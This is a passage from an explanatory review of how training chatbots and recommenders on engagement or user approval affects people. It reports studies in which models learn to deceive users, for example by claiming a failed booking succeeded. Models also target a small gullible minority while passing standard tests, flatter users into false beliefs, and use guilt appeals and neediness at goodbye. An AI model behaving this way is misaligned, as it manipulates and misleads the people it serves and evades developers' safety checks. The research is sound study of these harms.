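A company's choice of which chatbot to release could also act as an outer loop. If the company picks the candidate that brings the most people back over several weeks, that choice introduces a long horizon, even if training used only ratings of single replies. But a company compares far fewer versions than Krueger and colleagues did, so the effect would probably be weaker.

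In a second experiment, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site whose recommender had to predict which article each visitor would click. It could succeed by predicting better or by ending up with visitors who were easier to predict. The outer loop made predictions improve faster, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further, and made the audience narrow more quickly to a single type of reader. The drift was built into the simulation, where seeing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic, so the experiment shows only that a change in training method can speed up such drift.

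Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use a causal diagram to explain how the incentive arises. A recommendation affects a person's opinions, those opinions affect later clicks, and the clicks feed the training signal. If a system can raise its training signal through this path, it can learn what they call user tampering. They stress that it will not necessarily do so.

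To test whether a recommender would find such a weakness, researchers simulated one that offered each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. Drawing on research into polarisation on social media, they assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on articles from their own. They trained the recommender with Q-learning, which was also the model of human choice in the button experiments. With a left-wing user, the recommender learned what the person liked in roughly the first quarter of the session. In the next quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which the person rarely clicked, and in the second half it got clicks by showing left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this strategy on centrist users, whom the articles could not polarise.

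A simple comparison program, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whatever had worked best, achieved similar total engagement. Tampering therefore added little engagement, yet training repeatedly produced systems that tampered. A company that tracked only engagement would have had no reason to notice the tampering.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) used simulated users to estimate how much such changes might harm the user. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes that suited the content they expected to see. A recommender with a long horizon scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for one with a short horizon. But when the items users chose were scored by the users' initial tastes, the long-horizon recommender scored −0.08 and the short-horizon one 1.99. Initial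 tastes are an imperfect standard, since people's tastes also change for good reasons, so the study also scored the items by the tastes users would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The long-horizon recommender did worse by that standard too, at −1.09 against 2.01.

The long horizon was only part of the cause. A long-horizon recommender whose training signal also included both of these standards scored 6.21 by users' initial tastes and still scored 5.28 on engagement.

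All three simulations assume that content changes people in ways the system can benefit from, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose their set-up to make the incentive visible. Real tastes may change too slowly, or for too many other reasons, for a system to learn which of its outputs changed them. The button experiments are better evidence on this point because their adversary steered real people, though nobody checked whether the influence lasted. A chatbot can affect someone in far more ways than a system that chooses among three news sources, and researchers have since begun training language models on simulated users to see what the models learn.

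### A field test on Twitter

Mismeasurement is easier to test on a real platform than tampering, because researchers can ask people whether they want what the ranking shows them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this kind with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the tweets in a random order, mostly with the two sets mixed together, and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

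Twitter's ranking selected angrier tweets than the chronological feed did, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more tweets hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Reading the tweets it selected left people feeling worse about those opponents. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranking than without it, but participants in this study did not prefer the political tweets it chose.

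Comparing the ranking with accounts that people had chosen to follow helps to separate the ranking's effect from their own choices. However, what people say they want is not the same as what benefits them, and some may have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy angry tweets. The study also took a snapshot of each feed, so it supports the claim that engagement is a poor measure of what people want but provides no evidence that the ranking changed people.

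### Don't companies want lasting customers?

A company that drives its customers away loses money, whether it sells subscriptions or advertising. Training and selecting systems for retention over months might therefore make bad products lose out, and in some cases it does. Clickbait costs more than it earns over a long horizon, and Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies count how many people visit as well as how long they stay. If visits are getting longer but fewer people come, the product is probably moreish and of little benefit.

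Retention is a coarse measure, though, because people leave only when a product is no longer worth using. Suppose that potential users of the invented chatbot differ only in how good their alternatives are, with W spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and that each message is worth 3. Everyone keeps coming back until p reaches two-thirds, so a company that counts returning users would see no difference between p = 0 and p = 2/3. A company that counts total messages would choose exactly two-thirds. This is better for users than if everyone had W = 1, when the company would choose 0.8 and the benefit would fall to nothing, but average benefit still halves, from 4 to 2. If the company raised p further, the people with the best alternatives would leave first, leaving those with the least else to do.

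The Twitter study also gives some reason for doubt. Milli and colleagues predicted that the ranking would leave readers happier and less angry, because they assumed that platforms test their rankings for retention and that people return to what makes them feel good. Only this one of their five main predictions failed. Readers felt more of all four emotions measured, including anger.

Retention is least useful when the product changes the person. Kleinberg and colleagues leave out habit formation, though they acknowledge that it may play a major role in overuse. If stopping becomes unpleasant, people return to avoid the discomfort, and the company's figures look the same as if they had returned for the benefit. The product can also make a person's alternatives worse. Suppose someone has spent so many evenings with the chatbot that they have lost touch with friends, and their W has fallen from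 1 to 0.5. At p = 0.8, the formula used to give a net benefit of zero for a visit, and it now gives +3 because the alternative is worse. They will return more reliably, and a company that trains for retention will count this as a success.

Surveys could catch some of this. In the invented example at p = 0.8, people want to send 2 messages per visit but send 6, so a company could discover the problem by asking how long they had meant to stay. Asking Bob would not reveal it, because by then he would say he was getting exactly what he wanted.

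## What happened when language models were trained on users' approval

Researchers have tested the second premise more directly by training language models on the approval of simulated users. A few companies have also published results from training or selecting chatbots based on real users' reactions. The worst behaviour appeared in the simulations, where the researchers had written users who would approve of it.

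### Repeated training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot model that had already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked with simulated users, and a second language model decided whether each user would press thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot to produce more of the responses that earned a thumbs up and fewer of those that earned a thumbs down, then repeated the process with the updated version until approval levelled off.

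The researchers never instructed the model to manipulate anyone. A model's replies vary by chance, and the training method could only strengthen variations that had already appeared. Before training, the replies were harmless, with some exceptions. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued.

The team tried four settings. In the therapy setting, users said they strongly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and approved of replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage them and sometimes advised them on how to do it.

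In the booking setting, users asked the model to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give a thumbs down when the model told them about the error. After training, the model often told them that the booking had gone through. At other times it asked for more details as if it had never tried to book, or it cast doubt on the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This setting is probably the least contrived of the four, because anyone who couldn't see the error would be pleased to hear that their booking had succeeded.

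In the setting for advice on actions, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but it resembles the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories because the model gained approval by changing what the user did.

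In the political setting, users asked questions that revealed their opinions. The model already agreed with these opinions often before training, and afterwards it agreed strongly with even the most extreme ones.

### Two users in a hundred

Most people who tell a therapist about a drug problem don't want encouragement to take drugs. The researchers therefore changed the therapy setting so that most users approved of sound advice and only a minority approved of encouragement. Each user came with a short description, which implied that members of the exploitable minority were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot and that everyone else was independent.

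When just 2 percent of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while it gave the other 98 percent appropriate advice. Training favours this because it gets the most approval. In a simplified case with 100 users, suppose 98 approve only of sound advice and 2 approve only of encouragement. Sound advice for everyone gets 98 thumbs up, encouragement for everyone gets 2, and a model that tells the two groups apart gets all 100. Training produced this behaviour even though the gain over honest advice is tiny.

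The descriptions made the exploitable users easy to spot, and real users aren't labeled this way. However, Williams and colleagues got the same result without telling the model that these users were gullible, so other differences between the descriptions were enough to produce it.

Such targeting is hard for an outsider to notice. Someone who read 50 of these conversations at random would have a 36 percent chance of seeing none with an exploitable user (0.98 to the 50th power).

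### Filters, safety training and tests

The researchers tried two remedies. The first, mixing examples of safe behaviour into every round of training, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the training data.

Second, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that scored harm from 1 to 5 and one that treated the harmful conversations as examples of what to avoid. The filters often helped, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming false success, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. This is harder for a filter to catch and for a user to discover than a false claim that a ticket was booked.

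The filter failed partly because it missed subtle harm of this kind. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the harmful replies, but the model learned from the borderline ones that remained. These were enough to move it toward behaviour the filter would have rejected.

Standard tests also failed to expose the problem. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the scores often barely changed. When only 2 percent of the users in training were exploitable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. The tests probably lacked the cues that triggered the harmful replies. Adding safe examples to the training improved the scores but left most of the harm in place, so a developer who relied on these tests might wrongly conclude that the harm had been fixed.

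The researchers also asked a model trained in the therapy setting to write out its reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Training had never scored written reasoning, so the justifications were a side effect. They are poor evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produced the reply.

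The same harms emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model. These are still small models from 2024. The team also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, which in theory should lead to more manipulation, but training became unstable and the harm did not increase much. Their results therefore mostly concern pleasing users in the short term.

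The experiments' largest limitation is that they involved no real users. The simulated feedback contained weaknesses by design, so the experiments can't show how many real users would give a thumbs up to a response that encouraged their addiction. Williams and colleagues reply that a few would be enough, given the 2 percent result. They also cite work by Wen and colleagues in which training on human judgements led models to mislead real evaluators about whether an answer was correct. However, those evaluators were not rating answers to their own problems, and the stakes were lower.

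### When the model can't tell who wants flattery

A model can target particular users only if it has some way to recognise them. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested what happens when it has none. They used an existing method for training empathetic chatbots, which rewards the model according to how good a simulated user feels at the end of a conversation. In the method's standard set of simulated users, 24.6 percent privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, with this share set at different levels from 0 to 50 percent.

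They then gave the trained models 1,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was in the wrong. The forum had judged half of the posters to be at fault. The original model cleared 34 percent of those posters of blame, and training without validation-seekers barely changed that figure. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of validation-seekers raised it by 3 or 4 points. At 3 points per increase, training on a population in which half wanted validation would bring it to about 50 percent.

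The models could still tell the two groups of posters apart. With the standard set of users, they also cleared more of the posters who were not at fault, from 61 percent to between 67 and 78 percent. Similarly, adding ten marks to every exam keeps the ranking of the students the same but lets more of the weak ones pass.

Asking the model for honesty hardly helped. Among posters who were at fault, the share it cleared of blame rose after training by 11 percentage points when they asked to be told directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they didn't ask. Training on the approval of users who wanted to hear that they were right made the model more flattering even to users who wanted the truth.

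When Zhang and colleagues instead stated each user's goal during training, the models targeted users in a way similar to what Williams and colleagues had found. They told at least 96 percent of people who wanted validation that they were not at fault, whether or not that was true, and became stricter with at-fault posters who had other goals. A deployed chatbot probably falls between these conditions. Few users say that they want flattery, but a long conversation or a stored memory of earlier ones may reveal it. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory generally increases it.

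Replacing the user's feelings with a more neutral training signal, a general quality rating from a model that was not given the user's goal, did not solve the problem. Raising the proportion of validation-seekers from zero to half still increased the share of at-fault posters who were cleared after asking for honesty, by 13 percentage points instead of 17. The rating model was given users' reactions during the conversation, so their wish for validation probably influenced its ratings.

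Standard tests for sycophancy and empathy again missed most of the change. Zhang and colleagues also examined empathetic chatbot models that other groups had released. Five of the six usable ones cleared at-fault posters who had asked for honesty more often than the models they were built from did. Before running this test, the team had predicted the effect in two particular models, but only one clearly showed it. This comparison is weaker than the controlled experiment because the released models differ from their originals in many ways besides the mix of users. Like Williams and colleagues, the team used simulated users and language models as judges, though two human annotators mostly agreed with the judges on a sample of 150 replies.

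### Experiments on live users

Chai, a companion app, ran one of the earliest public experiments with real users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company made its chatbot more engaging without retraining it. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message. A separate scoring model, trained on earlier conversations, predicted which reply would do best, and the user saw only that one.

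In the simplest version, the scoring model predicted whether the user would keep talking. When Chai trained this model on 12 million examples and used it to select replies, conversations became about 50 percent longer, and the company reported gains of up to 70 percent. In a separate test, Chai assigned new users to different scoring models for 30 days and compared them with users whose chatbot had no scoring model.

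| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 of every 100 newcomers would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30 percent increase means 13 were.

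Choosing replies that prolonged the conversation did the least to bring people back. A user who doesn't ask for a different reply was presumably satisfied with the first one, so the second scoring model may have selected replies more for their quality than for their ability to hold attention. This fits the suggestion by Kleinberg and colleagues that a company should count visits as well as their length. The 30 percent gain in retention is therefore poor evidence of exploitation, since better conversation could explain much of it. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who stay longer enjoy the conversation more, and they published no measure of how users fared. Their paper is also a company preprint with an "X" in place of some numbers.

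Meta later trained a model using live user reactions. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a scoring model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They added this prediction to existing training signals for helpfulness and safety, then tested the resulting models on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

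Giving the predicted hearts a weight of 0.1, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent. A weight of 0.3 raised it by 28 percent, or about three more hearts per 10,000 messages if the starting rate was near the average. The model's tone became more positive and "bubbly". Both versions scored lower on safety than the version trained without hearts, and the one with the larger weight lost more helpfulness.

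When training put too much weight on heart reactions, the model began ending its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" This may have worked because Meta's users often gave hearts as they said goodbye. The behavior is harmless compared with anything in the therapy setting, but both arose because training reinforced whatever got the reaction. The scoring model also gave lower scores to some appropriate refusals, since people rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. Han and colleagues left most of this bias in place and relied on the separate safety signal to counteract it.

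People who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A 10-percentage-point difference in that share was associated with 8 percent higher odds. The link may only reflect that people who already liked the chatbot gave more hearts and came back more often.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a widely used chatbot becoming more sycophantic after its developer changed the training. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

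OpenAI had combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback and memory, that had each looked beneficial alone. It believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the changes were combined, it's not possible to tell from OpenAI's early assessment how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed, whereas Zhang and colleagues could isolate the effect of the users they added.

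The checks before release failed much as the tests had in the simulations. The model generally did well in OpenAI's evaluations of its behaviour, and users who tried it liked it. None of the checks required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because users had responded well. OpenAI had relied on users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, so a flaw that made users like the model more would get through both steps.

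OpenAI first tried to limit the damage by changing the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. It began withdrawing the update the next day, and restoring the previous version took about a day. The company promised to include tests for sycophancy in its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good.

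OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people regret after acting on it. But Carroll and colleagues' analysis of long horizons suggests that it could also reward a model for changing users so that they are easier to satisfy, depending on how OpenAI measures satisfaction.

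Some users remained devoted to GPT-4o after OpenAI restored it. When OpenAI prepared to retire the model in February 2026, 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, which Fortune estimated at about 100,000 people. Some complained that the newer GPT-5.2 was not on the same wavelength. The April update doesn't explain their loyalty, because OpenAI had withdrawn it within days.

### How people rated conversations with Claude

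*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about which real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, people approve of. The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, used an automated system to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, which means a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot.

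Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might seriously distort a person's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software.

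When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with them and rarely by inventing facts. In one group of conversations, people saw ordinary events such as technical glitches as proof that someone was persecuting them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, it affirmed people's claims that they were prophets or divine beings. The researchers also found signs in about 1 conversation in 2,000 that someone had actually adopted a false belief, and some of these people had ended relationships or lost money as a result.

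Sharma and colleagues examined how people rated such conversations, using a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice, or adopted its moral judgement, against their own values. These low ratings are unsurprising, because the researchers identified many of these cases by the user's expressions of regret.

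People who adopt a false belief usually don't know it is false, so they have no reason to give a thumbs down. A company that trained a model on these ratings would therefore partly reward misleading replies. But the study can't show that people liked the misleading part, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People may also rate personal conversations more generously than failed attempts to fix code, although the pattern held within individual subject areas.

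Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. Anthropic had released new models shortly before then, but the increase was gradual, and the mix of people who left ratings may also have changed.

The automatic ratings are approximate. More than 95 percent were within one level of a human's rating, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

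The study also tested a preference model, a scoring model that stands in for human judgement during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers had Claude write 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering answers. Claude then answered each one 32 times, and the preference model picked the best from larger and larger groups of answers. If it had favoured disempowering answers, they would have become more common as the groups grew, but their share stayed roughly constant. The preference model therefore neither favoured disempowering answers, as the users who left ratings apparently did, nor selected against them.

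### Which signals companies use

These studies show that training on approval can lead models to exploit users, and that some companies have trained on users' reactions. It is much less clear how strongly those reactions shape current chatbots. Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback is still central to training, though developers now often combine it with examples that AI systems generate from written principles. Their description covers feedback from paid raters as well as users.

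OpenAI's use of such signals seems to have gone well beyond one update. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes a method that staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two responses and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions trained heavily on these choices did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. But the model was so popular that engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned against overusing them.

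The Decoder, a technology news site, relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI was prioritizing engagement metrics in the later stages of training to get people to log in daily. The Decoder linked this to ChatGPT's habit of ending answers with several suggestions for what to ask next, and mentioned objections from inside the company. This account is second-hand and comes from unnamed sources, but it is consistent with OpenAI's own statement that it tracks how often people return.

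Even if a company confirmed that it trains on user feedback, outsiders would not know how much difference the feedback makes. In Meta's trial, tripling the weight on predicted hearts roughly tripled the increase in hearts, but both versions could be described as "trained on user feedback".

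## Which chatbot behaviours reward the user, and when they count as manipulation

Outsiders rarely learn how a company trained its chatbot, but they can observe how it behaves. Researchers have documented several behaviours that give people a reason to stay or come back, including agreement, appeals when they say goodbye, relationship points and displays of need. Training on approval can produce some of these, as the experiments with simulated users showed for flattery. But programmers write a points system by hand, and a chatbot may plead with a user to stay because its training text includes novels in which people plead. Finding one of these behaviours in an app is therefore weak evidence that engagement optimisation produced it.

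### Flattery and agreement

A chatbot that agrees with a user gives them approval, and after a quarrel the agreement may also relieve their guilt. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in Science in March 2026, measured how often 11 AI models endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. On ordinary requests for advice, the models did so nearly 50 percent more often than people did. They sided with the poster in 51 percent of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, which included pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

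The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the same forum, again on the side that readers had judged wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants who received agreement felt more in the right, by 62 and 43 percent in the imagined conflicts and by 25 percent in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or repair the relationship, by 28, 21 and 10 percent respectively. In all three experiments, they showed the greater trust and wish to return described earlier.

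These figures compare agreement with disagreement. Someone who had read no reply might have fallen anywhere between the two groups, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people humbler. The effects were much smaller when the conflict was real, perhaps because people already had firm views about it. No crowd had judged the participants with real conflicts to be at fault, so some of those who became more certain may have been right.

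The experiments also help identify which part of a flattering reply affects people's judgement. A warm, informal tone had no significant effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Nor did it matter whether the researchers attributed the reply to a person or an AI. But agreement influenced people more when they saw the adviser as objective, which suggests that it works best when people take it for an honest assessment. In an exploratory analysis in the preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or how that person might see it, which may also help explain their effect.

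### Appeals at the moment of goodbye

Some people say goodbye to an AI before ending a chat, as they would to a friend. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11.5 to 23.2 percent of conversations, depending on the chatbot, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. When a user says goodbye, the app is about to lose them, but the companion can still reply.

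To test how companions respond to a goodbye, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. In each of 1,200 conversations, it chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. The companion responded with one of six emotional tactics 37 percent of the time. Some replies appealed to guilt ("You're leaving already?"), some tempted the user to stay ("By the way I took a selfie today"), and some described the character physically holding the user back. If this rate and the farewell rates applied to the same app, these tactics would appear in roughly 4 to 9 percent of its conversations, and more often among its most talkative users.

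De Freitas and colleagues then tried the tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats and found that they raised engagement after the goodbye to up to 14 times its usual level. People normally do very little in a chat after saying goodbye, so even the largest increase can amount to a few extra messages.

People stayed out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Reward learning fits the people who stayed out of curiosity, because they found out what the companion had to say, but it fits the angry ones poorly, since someone who stays to object to the pressure gains little that would bring them back. In the last experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app and speak badly of it, especially when the language was needy or coercive.

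A guilt appeal may lengthen a user's current visit but reduce later ones. Chai's 30-day test suggested the same pattern, since choosing replies that prolonged the conversation did the least to bring people back. Training a chatbot to increase session length would reinforce guilt appeals, but training it to increase return visits might eliminate them.

### Levels, points and daily gifts

Companion apps also borrow rewards from games. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, audited Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi as they stood in November 2025, following a script from sign-up to cancelling a subscription. Replika, Linky and Paradot tracked the user's relationship with a character as a level. Users could raise it through certain actions, which unlocked features such as more "intimacy". Paradot users also earned "relationship points".

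The same three apps gave users virtual currency for the first visit of each day, and Linky put this gift on the screen that sells subscriptions. A daily gift is close to continuous reinforcement for one visit a day, but it does nothing to encourage a second. Linky also had actual slot-machine games and let users spend virtual currency on random draws for cards of varying rarity.

Levels and points are more visible than flattery, so a user can often see which behaviour the app is rewarding, although Paradot sometimes raised a level without explaining why. It is less obvious whether levels and points are objectionable. In their audit, Rauh and colleagues looked for dark patterns, meaning interfaces that steer people against their own interests to benefit the designer. Their annotators sometimes disagreed about whether common practices, such as locking features until the user reaches a certain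 level, were dark patterns. The audit examined designs but not their effects, so it can't show that levels or gifts brought anyone back.

The researchers also told each companion that they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss the user deeply. Linky's and Replika's characters asked why. HiWaifu's message was slightly guilt-inducing but ended with the character walking away. Because these were single replies, another attempt might have produced different ones. Rauh and colleagues suspect that such pleas influence users, citing a trial in which relationship-seeking AI, which behaves as if it wants a personal bond, increased users' distress at separation.

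### Companions that need looking after

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, most of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. From these accounts, they define "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships to get them to serve the product's interests instead of their own.

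One student told his AI companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began asking what was worrying it. Another participant's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, however often she swore that she did. A third participant's companion blocked her when they argued. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay for more. Her reward was relief from distress that the product itself had caused.

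The most alarming companion in the study threatened suicide when its user tried to leave, but another user had modelled that character on a mentally ill man in a novel, so the model may have been playing the role it was given. A different companion told a woman that it might be good for her to go out and talk to people, and that it was always there for her. The participants were few and self-selected, and they chose which chats to share, so their accounts show that these behaviours occur in products people use, but not how common they are.

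De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, proposes an explanation for why needy AI companions are hard to leave. Attachment leads people to seek comfort when they are distressed, and a separate caregiving tendency leads them to give comfort when someone else seems distressed. A companion that acts hurt when its user leaves engages both, so leaving means giving up a source of comfort and also abandoning someone who seems to be in need. De Freitas calls this caregiving-system capture.

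This account is largely a hypothesis. De Freitas cites the farewell research as direct evidence, but those experiments traced the extra engagement to curiosity and anger, and needy language was among the most off-putting. However, the participants came from the general public and had known the companion only for the length of a study. Caregiving might matter more to someone who has been attached to a companion for several months.

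The paper makes two predictions that could settle the question, but it tests neither. The first is that guilt appeals will delay people longer if experimenters first strengthen their attachment, for instance by giving them a companion that remembers them. The second is that where companions displace human company, users' sense of responsibility for the AI will explain some of the displacement beyond what is explained by the comfort they get from the AI.

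### Four marks of manipulation

Calling these behaviours rewarding doesn't settle whether they are manipulative, and philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, identify four marks that recur in discussions of it:

- Incentive: the behaviour raises the system's training signal.
- Intent: the behaviour can be understood as the product of reasoning or planning about how it serves an objective.
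- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Harm: the person ends up worse off than if the system had not behaved this way.

Carroll and colleagues find problems with each of these marks, so they don't combine them into a definition. A system can have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it, or behave manipulatively without one by imitating its training text. There is no agreed way to measure intent in a machine, but if a definition leaves intent out, a single harmful reply that the model produced by chance could count as manipulation. Judging harm requires deciding which changes in a person are bad. For example, changing the default on an organ donor form exploits people's inertia, yet many consider the result good.

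Covertness comes closest to being a requirement for manipulation. When a person knows about the influence, Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if they don't. A chatbot's pleading when a user says goodbye fits neither description well. People notice and resent the pleading, so it isn't very covert, but they can still close the app, so they aren't coerced in the ordinary sense of having only one acceptable choice. Another definition in the literature, manipulation as a form of pressure, describes this case better.

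Kirk and colleagues avoid the problem of intent with their concept of social reward hacking, in which social cues raise an AI system's training signal at the user's long-term expense. The concept combines two older ideas, reward hacking and social engineering. Reward hacking, where "reward" means the training signal, is raising that signal in a way the designers didn't want, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean. A romance fraudster who builds trust to get at someone's money is using social engineering.

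This concept requires an incentive and a harm, but not a plan or concealment. Kirk and colleagues give flattery and emotional resistance to ending a relationship as examples. Researchers can apply the concept without looking for intentions inside a model, but they must show long-term harm. The sycophancy and farewell experiments measured people's reactions soon after a reply or a chat, so they can't establish long-term harm on their own.

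### A trial of hidden aims

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested how a chatbot with a concealed aim affects people's decisions. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about money, such as which product to buy, or about emotional problems, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking with one of three chatbots. The first tried to help them. The second had secret instructions to steer them toward a harmful option. The third also had a hidden aim, plus psychological tactics such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

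| Share of cases or participants | Helpful chatbot | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, money decisions | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, emotional decisions | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, money decisions | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, emotional decisions | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

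The paper's abstract gives somewhat different figures for the money decisions, 35.8 percent for the helpful chatbot and 62.3 percent for the one with only a hidden aim, but the pattern is the same. A hidden aim made harmful switches much more common, and adding tactics gave no clear overall advantage. In the money decisions, people's ratings of the harmful target moved further with the tactics (0.68 standard deviations relative to the helpful chatbot's group) than without them (0.48). With emotional problems, the ratings moved less with the tactics (0.34) than without them (0.56). The tactics may also have made the hidden aim easier to detect, since more than twice as many people mentioned a hidden motive in the money decisions when the chatbot used tactics.

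The trial suggests that a list of tactics would make a poor definition of manipulation, because the second chatbot, which had no such list, did about as much damage. It may have used some of the tactics anyway, since language models are trained on plenty of sales talk, so the result doesn't show that charm and guilt don't work. The third chatbot relied mostly on pleasant tactics. On emotional decisions, it tried to induce pleasure in 45.8 percent of its replies and guilt in only 5.1 percent.

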